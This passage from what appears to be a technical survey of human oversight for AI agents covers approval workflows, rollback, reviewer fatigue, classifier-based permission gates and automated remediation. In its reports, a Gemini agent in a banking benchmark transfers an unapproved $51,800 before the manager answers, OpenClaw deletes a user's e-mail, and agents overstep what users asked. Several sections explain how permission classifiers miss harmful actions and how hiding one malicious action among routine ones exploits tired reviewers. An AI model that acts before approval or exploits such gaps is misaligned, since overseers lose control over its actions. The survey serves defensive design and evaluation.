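Accepting a deviation once is a separate decision from approving it for future cases, so the interface should offer both "accept this once" and "add this effect to the approved list". After the refund of 36 instead of 35 for the phone case, a reviewer might sensibly let the customer keep the extra unit because recovering it would cost more than it's worth. That shouldn't authorise the agent to overpay on the next thousand orders. Adding an effect to the approved list probably requires somebody with authority over the business rule.

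Partial rollback requires the most knowledge from a reviewer, even though it looks like the careful choice. If a reviewer resets invoice 4711 to pending and leaves the notification in place, the vendor learns of a payment that the accounts don't show. Neither the original state nor the agent's result contained that contradiction. A preview of the state after the partial rollback would help the reviewer more than a list of reversible steps.

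Compensation can also leave the reviewer less certain about what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* treats a timeout during compensation as a new unknown, so the reviewer also needs an option to query the service and wait. The screen should show "refund requested, result unknown" until an answer arrives.

Sato's six types don't include any of these remedies by name. A designer could let the reviewer redirect the agent to "remove the notification", but would have to define and test that action beforehand.

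### While the decision is pending

During an escalation, Sato's controller rejects every change the agent's session requests. The agent may still read data, check the status of the escalation and plan its next steps. Sato calls this prohibition absolute, but another part of the draft lets the operator continue the action the agent originally declared while a person reviews a departure from it. Implementers must decide which rule applies.

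Other designs differ in how much of the agent's work they pause during a review. Tallam's architecture suspends the agent until a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow replies. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) pauses only the action that needs approval. The agent receives a reference number, works on other tasks and gets a message when the decision arrives, so one slow reviewer doesn't hold up the whole job.

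Deciding which tasks are separate is the difficult part. A reasonable rule would let an action continue if it doesn't use the disputed effect, doesn't change the same data and can be undone. For example, while a reviewer considers invoice 4711, the agent could register a new invoice from another vendor. It shouldn't calculate the month's total payments, because that figure depends on whether 4711 counts as paid.

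An agent may also fail to wait for approval. In one case from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, an agent running on Google's Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence for a larger sum. It requested approval for $51,800 at 09:35:57, saw at 09:37:34 that the request was still pending, and transferred the money at 09:38:59. The manager approved the request at 09:42:10. The benchmark rightly gave the attempt no credit, since a refusal at that point would have come three minutes after the money had gone. In another attempt, the agent waited for approval of the same sum and received full credit. The transfer system itself should have rejected the unapproved amount.

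Freezing an obedient agent's session doesn't solve this completely, because other programs and people can still act on what the agent has already done. The mail service may collect a notification, or a colleague may close the month's accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch in 80 cases with varied arrangements of tasks, and it blocked invalid later steps, but it can stop only the tasks that check with it. If dependent work has already run, a reviewer who rejects the first action also has to decide what to do about that work, so the escalation record should list it.

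An approval can become outdated before it is carried out. In Bhadane and colleagues' example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when made but no longer applies. They therefore distinguish an *approval*, the recorded decision, from an *allowance*, the current permission to act. The controller cancels the allowance when a fact behind the approval changes.

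Bhadane and colleagues tested this on 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. The controller held 14 of the affected actions before they ran and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. A comparison system that never rechecked its approvals let all 15 through. The controller also required more human attention, raising the number of proposals sent to a person from five to 14 out of 43. The comparison favors the new design, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and, as they acknowledge, a simpler system that checked current policy just before each action would catch many of the same changes.

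Rechecking an approval whenever anything in the case changes would be excessive. In a separate set of five cases with many irrelevant events, that method triggered 74 new checks and needlessly cancelled five approvals, while monitoring only the facts behind each approval triggered no new checks. The narrower method depends on someone having listed those facts correctly.

In both *Faramesh* (2026) and *Right to History* (2026), a person's approval sends the action through the checks again instead of executing it directly. *Agent-First Tool API* resumes from a saved copy of the request, which guarantees that its arguments haven't changed. But the same arguments can have different effects an hour later, so the saved request also needs to be checked again.

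### When nobody answers

AWS's guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval requests without a timeout as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

Sato gives each reviewer at least 60 seconds. The controller by default sends a reminder after five minutes without activity, and after three unanswered reminders it times the reviewer out. It must notify the next person within 30 seconds of a timeout, or move on at once if it can't deliver the request.

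These rules don't limit the total waiting time to the time left for a useful decision. Three reviewers with 20 minutes each could take an hour, but the notification about invoice 4711 was due to go out at 14:30. Deferrals have the same problem, because Sato lets each reviewer defer once for up to the original time limit. Someone who received the request at 14:05 with 20 minutes to answer could extend the deadline to 14:45, and by then the vendor would have the message. The controller should set every time limit by counting back from the moment an option disappears. If little time remains, it should contact several people at once.

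An acknowledgement shouldn't stop the clock either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes the time until a person acknowledges a handover from the time until that person has competent control, and recommends measuring what the agent does in between. Someone woken at three in the morning may acknowledge the handover within a minute but need another fifteen to understand the problem.

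A reviewer may also answer that somebody else should decide. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, has a separate message for this, so that nobody confuses an abstention with silence. CHAP also supports short questions with a stated default. In one example, an agent asks a personnel team whether parental leave treats adoption like birth. The choices are "yes", "no" and "case by case". If nobody replies, "case by case" applies, which is a good default because it leaves the employee with no promise.

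For an action with existing effects, a default can stop the agent, let it continue or roll the effects back. Each of these is sometimes wrong:

- Suppose an agent is moving a booking service to a new server. It has switched off the old one and not yet started the new one when an unexpected file triggers an escalation. Stopping there leaves customers without a service all night, while continuing for another minute would have restored it.
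- When OpenClaw was deleting Summer Yue's e-mail, continuing by default would have meant that every minute without an answer cost her more messages.
- Suppose an agent cancels an access key that an intruder is using, and the comparison finds that a reporting job has also lost its access. An automatic rollback would restore the report and let the intruder back in.

Sato requires the operator to choose in advance what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer. The controller may pass the request on, suspend the object, end the session or approve the action automatically. It can't automatically approve actions the operator has classed as high-value, or any action once the last reviewer has failed to answer. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ends or holds an unanswered action, and *Right to History* counts silence as rejection. These are sensible defaults for an action that hasn't run.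 Once an action has run, a hold leaves its effects in place, and they may spread, so the default has to specify what happens to each effect as well as to the agent.

A reviewer's answer can also arrive just after the default has taken effect. Sato's controller rejects and logs the late answer, which prevents two conflicting decisions. The reviewer then needs to see what the default did and which options remain. Otherwise, someone who pressed "keep the message" at 14:26 may assume that it went out.

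### Record what the reviewer changed

Sato's *decision rationale record* contains a category, an explanation, an optional reference (such as an incident number) and, for a termination, the safety reason. Nobody can edit it afterwards. The controller checks that the required fields are filled in, but not whether the explanation makes sense.

A termination needs this record, but an ordinary approval usually doesn't, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. Stopping an agent is therefore more work than letting it continue, which unfortunately encourages a tired reviewer to let it continue. Requiring one sentence for either choice would be fairer, at least where the effects are hard to reverse.

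CHAP's *override artefact* records what the reviewer changed as well as why. It contains:

- a reference to the agent's original version
- the exact differences
- the resulting version
- the reviewer, the time and the reasons
- tags and the policies that applied
- optionally, a flag called `intent_preserved`

The flag is true if the reviewer expressed the same decision better and false if the reviewer made a different one. In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a law firm partner raises a liability cap from 12 to 24 months of fees, which counts as a new decision. In another, a reviewer warms the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. They mark the intent as preserved, although the credit could count as a new decision. Statistics based on this flag will depend on how reviewers distinguish a new decision from a better expression of the old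 one.

CHAP's override is meant for edits to an agent's work, such as a draft, but it adapts well to effects. For invoice 4711, the override could record the list of approved effects as the original version and the added notification as the difference. If reviewers accept the same notification thirty times, the tags will show that somebody should correct the list. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers can be rushed or biased. They also acknowledge that the protocol can't stop somebody from approving without reading.

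The decision and its result need separate entries because a rollback can fail halfway. After the runtime carries out the decision, the observer should measure the state again and record the result. CHAP similarly records a rollback by adding a correction to the log without deleting earlier entries. An auditor can then see the mistake, the order and the repair.

### Invoice 4711 after the message has gone

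Suppose this time that the mail service sends notifications immediately, so the vendor received the message before the comparison ran. The invoice is marked as paid, the agent is paused, and nobody has checked whether the bank sent the money. The reviewer considers three options:

- Accept the deviation. The invoice stays marked as paid, the message stands, and the runtime releases the reconciliation job.
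- Roll back the database. The runtime sets the invoice to pending and deletes the notification row.
- Compensate. The runtime sets the invoice to pending, keeps the notification row, and sends a correction saying that payment hasn't gone out yet.

| Option | If the bank has paid | If the bank has not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The accounts, the message and the bank agree | The accounts and the message are both wrong, and the vendor waits for money that nobody plans to send |
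| Roll back | The message is right, but the invoice is wrongly pending and somebody may pay it twice | The invoice is right, but the vendor still believes the false message |
| Compensate | The invoice and the correction are both wrong, and somebody may pay twice | The invoice is right and the vendor knows that the payment is still to come |

Rollback is the only option that restores the database exactly, but it isn't the best choice in either column. It also removes the row showing what the company told the vendor, so a colleague who takes the vendor's call would have to search the audit log for that information.

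The reviewer should therefore keep the agent and the reconciliation job paused, block any payment of this invoice, and ask the bank whether it has already paid. The mail schedule no longer sets a deadline, but the vendor may ship goods because of the message, so the question can't wait until the end of the month. If the bank confirms payment, the reviewer accepts the notification and records the bank's reference as the reason. If the bank confirms that it hasn't paid and has no payment in progress, the reviewer sends the correction and resets the invoice. The invoice can then return to the payment queue with a new approval.

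## Measure what human reviewers catch

Reviewers can choose well among these options only if they notice what is wrong, and people who answer many requests often don't. *Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from approving one routine request after another, is a common argument for letting a program answer most requests instead.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on what human reviewers catch. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command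 never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tried the same commands on *auto mode*, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission requests with a classifier, in this case a language model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89%. Anthropic gives the 800 and the 6 in this table, and the other two counts follow by subtraction:

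| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Asking these testers for a second opinion would have added little, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. Having the classifier raise an alarm and leaving the decision to a person also seems risky. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked, although an alarm would presumably have made them look harder.

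Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early on testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way, such as working faster.

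Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are probably easier to judge because they describe the work at the level at which users think about it. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure a difference in people's ability to spot danger.

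Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that stops asking after repeated approvals may therefore be learning from decisions the reviewer made while tired or rushed.

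The tester study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But knowing about the evaluation could also have made the testers more careful than usual. The report also gives no false-block rate for the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

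Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded severity, and "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have had riskier work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

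### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program handles an action as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search run without a classifier check. So do edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that people can review them through version control.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
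3. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents a persuasive excuse from influencing the decision.

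The full procedure blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites history that other people may be using.

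Suppose ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous. With these error rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless commands. Roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms, and a person who had to review every block would soon learn to approve the blocked commands. Returning the block to the agent avoids this, as long as the agent looks for a safer way instead of disguising the same command.

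Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). So its errors affect many people who never chose it.

### 11% missed in one test and 81% in another

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and got a far worse result. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and the researchers judged each one against a reference answer. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

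One reason is that 36.8% of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. An agent that lacks the expected command for deleting something can often get the same effect by editing the file that records the system's state. This happened most in cleanup tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9%. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did evaluate.

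| Test | What auto mode should have stopped | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study | One clearly dangerous command per session | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's earlier evaluation | 52 real actions beyond what users wanted | 17% | 0.4%, on a separate set of ordinary calls |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Changes beyond what an ambiguous request allowed | 81.0% | Not reported in the summary of results |
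| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier evaluated | The same | 70.3% | 31.9% |

These figures measure different abilities. The tester study measured whether the classifier could recognise a command that almost anybody would call dangerous. Ji and colleagues measured whether it could tell the limits of the user's permission when the user hadn't stated them. A classifier can easily be good at the first task and poor at the second, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The tester study's 11% isn't one either, because real mistakes are often less obvious than a planted command. The tests also took place months apart, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project contains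 unsaved changes.

Ji and colleagues compared the classifier with a reference answer, not with people, so their test doesn't show that a person would have done better. But the person who wrote an ambiguous request knows what they meant, so a vague target is a good reason to ask them a short question before the work starts.

Some mistakes are not visible in either the request or the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What the command removes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two examples it deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container after saving a snapshot. A language model then reads a short report of the observed effects and decides whether to keep them or roll them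 back.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the existing systems was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so its result doesn't describe auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. Caper can't undo effects outside its container, so it cuts off network access. Still, the results agree with the EffectMatch results on hidden triggers.

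### When asking more often makes a system less safe

If a reviewer's attention declines with use, each unnecessary question makes the next answer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simulation. A program gives each of 125 possible agent actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer is not a person but a formula for the probability of catching a dangerous action:

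r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The probability of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 90% at the 30th and 50% at the 50th. From the 65th onward, the probability stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can get through because the program never asked about it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. The safest share of actions to escalate was below 100% at every capacity that Turan tried:

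| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the policy escalated only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions, but with enough of them it worked just as well.

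The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety, but it doesn't show that this happens in real workplaces. The result follows almost directly from the formula, as Turan says, and he assumed the formula's numbers instead of fitting them to data from people. He also decided himself which actions to label as risky. Three reviewers played by a language model agreed only moderately with one another on those labels, so a different labeller might find a different optimal amount of review.

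Anthropic's testers give some support to the falling curve, since their catch rate fell by more than two thirds. But it started at about 17%, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh. With reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers, no choice of how often to ask would make the system safe, so most of the protection would have to come from elsewhere. Turan's program is also limited to running an action or asking about it. If it could block an action or reliably undo one, not asking the reviewer would be less dangerous than in the simulation.

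### Taking over too late

The tests so far concern approval before an action. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a person takes over a job that an agent has already begun. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace to two groups. In the first, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard inquiries, and they handled the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled all inquiries themselves.

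A monitoring program handed a chat to the worker when the agent reached a technical limit or when the customer seemed upset. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The researchers compared each type of chat with similar ones that workers had handled without the agent:

| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Duration | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week |
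|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a technical limit | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The program detected an upset customer | 954 | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| The worker stepped in | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |

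When the agent reached a technical limit, the handover took extra time but preserved quality. Handovers of upset customers went badly, and the workers who received them replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than workers in the other handovers. Wang and colleagues think that the agent usually handed over too late, when workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier and got better results.

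This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba assigned workers at random but didn't randomize the type of handover. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the inquiry, but a customer who became upset with the agent may have been harder to please from the start. Some of the difference attributed to timing may therefore be due to the customers.

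Agents that change databases or files should therefore escalate at the first measured deviation or when they run out of permitted options. By the time a customer complains, the agent may have attempted several repairs that the reviewer must also untangle. The experiment also gives some evidence that delegating routine work frees attention. Supervising workers switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher.

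### Fewer decisions, with better evidence

People don't automatically answer requests better when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven that overstepped, after a model allowed the other eight. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, even though most of the requests it saw should have been refused.

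A third group could write rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a designer can't rely on reviewers to notice when their review is weak. Eighteen requests are too few to show much about fatigue, and some approvals weren't really mistakes. For example, most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Still, Yan's results suggest that reviewers find the hard questions just as difficult after the easy ones are removed.

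Better evidence has a stronger effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looked harmless but contained the raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

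| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

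Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The study was small and exploratory. Its volunteers only had to review requests, and every other request was malicious, which probably explains why they did much better than Anthropic's testers even with the barest screen.

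Good evidence takes time to read. At the median times in this study, a reviewer would need about 27 minutes a day to answer 100 requests with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. Few people will spend an hour a day on permission requests, so a company that wants careful answers has to ask less often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and monitoring it through measures such as reading time and the share of planted errors caught. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

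Reviewers will still take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the study took place. The developers aimed for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Designers should expect this and make the evidence reviewers rely on as trustworthy as possible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long display of an agent's steps, so adding detail won't necessarily help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the request whether the action can be undone, which would at least help a busy reviewer decide which requests to check more carefully.

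Nearly all of this evidence is about whether people block an action, not whether they choose the right repair afterwards. Anthropic's testers never had to choose between rolling back an action and sending the vendor a correction, and their 13.6% result doesn't show that a program would repair the damage better. Somebody who reviews an action afterwards can see its effects, but also has to work out what has happened since and which remedy would make things worse. None of these experiments tested how well people do that.

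## Measure what automatic remediation repairs and breaks

Researchers have tested how well programs choose and carry out repairs, usually by planting faults in a small copy of a cloud service. The better programs fixed between half and nine tenths of the faults. To guard against its own mistakes, each could undo a repair, try it in a simulation first, or leave the decision to a person. None of the tests gave engineers the same faults to fix, so they don't show whether programs make better repairs than people.

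### Undo a repair that makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of four AI agents for services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair. The fourth is the undo agent with its undo stack. To decide when a repair has made things worse, STRATUS gives each state of the service a severity:

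severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.
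4. A separate check decides whether the failure is over. If it isn't, the repair agent tries another plan, up to nine times.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting rule *transactional no-regression*: between attempts, severity never exceeds the level at which the incident began. The proof is short, because an attempt that stays can't have raised the severity, and the undo agent removes any attempt that did. It needs three assumptions:

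- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each attempt contains a limited number of commands.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, but Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still a practical challenge, for instance when a command affects something outside the system. The first assumption is also fragile. The lock that enforces it applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer could presumably change the service during an attempt and lose that change in the rollback.

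The rule also doesn't limit severity during an attempt. In one of the paper's illustrations, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The intermediate values, which the paper calls hidden, are hidden only from the other agents, so customers would have to use the service while its severity was 30.

Undoing failed attempts still made a large difference. Chen and colleagues tested three versions on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures:

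| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1 minute |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Undo the last attempt, then retry | 9 | 14 minutes |

The first plan failed in 11 of 13 cases, and retrying without undoing the failed repair fixed only one of those 11. The best competing agent solved six problems in under four minutes. All of these results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better, but the comparison between versions is fair because they used the same model.

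A second benchmark, ITBench, provides weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarting one component after another. This counted as a repair because the planted fault disappeared whenever the affected software restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on a real service whose configuration is wrong, because the restarted software would load the same wrong configuration.

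### Try the repair in a sandbox

Another approach is to test a repair before it touches the live service. In GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose, a language model suggests repairs of five types: restart a service, move work off it, redirect traffic, limit the rate of requests, or restore an earlier configuration. A *sandbox*, here a simulated copy of the service that replays the last five minutes of measurements, estimates which other services each repair would disrupt. The program then calculates its confidence that it could safely reverse the repair:

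confidence = 1 − (B / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

B is the *blast radius*, the simulated damage to services up to three links away, weighted by their traffic. Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for this incident. The reversibility r depends on the type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring a configuration. A repair runs automatically if its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.6 by default, and otherwise a person decides.

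This formula has two odd consequences. Restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.90, so it would pass the default gate however much damage the simulation predicted. And the score of a restart depends on the other repairs in the model's list. A restart with a blast radius of 2 scores 0.10 and goes to a person if that is the largest blast radius in the list. If the list also includes a repair with a blast radius of 5, the same restart scores 0.64 and runs. A fixed upper limit on B would prevent both problems.

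Cai and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in a small social network and ran each 100 times.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services that the repair damaged | Average recovery time | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules written by hand | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Language model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
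| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the reduction in damage, and it needs no simulation. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) similarly limits its model to seven types of action and uses a small program to check each proposed action before it runs.

The sandbox adds an average of 8.2 seconds per repair, which is little compared with the damage a bad repair can do. GuardedAct sent 35% of its repairs to a person but was only 8.8 seconds slower overall than the limited model. Beyond the sandbox delay, that leaves practically no time for anyone to read the requests, so the recovery times can't reflect real human review.

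The threshold determines how often people have to decide:

| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovered | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

The harm rate is a different measure from the damage to healthy services in the previous table, which was 5.2% at the default threshold. Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. The lower end looks better to me, because going from 0.55 to 0.70 nearly doubles the number of questions and loses eight recoveries in every 100, while harm can fall by less than four percentage points.

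### Act, ask, wait or do nothing

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses between running a repair, escalating to a person, waiting for more evidence and deliberately doing nothing. GuardedAct, by contrast, assumes that something needs doing. The 2026 model is designed to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping *false remediations*, repairs that fail or make matters worse, within a limit that the operator sets.

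The model estimates three risks for each repair: how far its effects would spread (its blast radius), how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain the outcome is. It measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache. A repair that exceeds the limit on any one risk is ruled out, so a narrow blast radius can't make up for an irreversible effect.

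Dai and colleagues planted 11 kinds of fault in Train Ticket, a simulated booking service made up of 41 smaller services. The model learned from the decisions of a simulated operator that sometimes acted at random.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for each fault | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
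| Dai and colleagues' model without its risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| The full model | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full model slightly exceeded the 10% budget, which the paper calls a hard requirement. Its improvement over fixed rules may also be smaller than it looks, because resolved incidents include those that a person fixed after an escalation. And if the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as the definition of the budget suggests, then about 17.6% of the decisions that didn't go to a person were false remediations, hardly fewer than with fixed rules. But escalating more often isn't enough by itself, since another learned method in the test escalated 49.5% of decisions and still had 13.8% false remediations.

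The model escalates less when the engineers on call are busy. This saves their attention, but it could be dangerous because engineers are often busiest during the worst outages. A program that acts without them more often at those times could add a bad repair to an incident that nobody has had time to understand. When the queue is long, waiting or containing the problem would usually be better.

### Let a supervisor step in once

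A program can also supervise an agent and correct it before the damage happens. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent e-mails and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, an AI supervisor saw the work so far and could replace the action with a different one. The supervisor didn't know whether the job was heading for success, and it could step in only once per job, after which the agent carried on alone.

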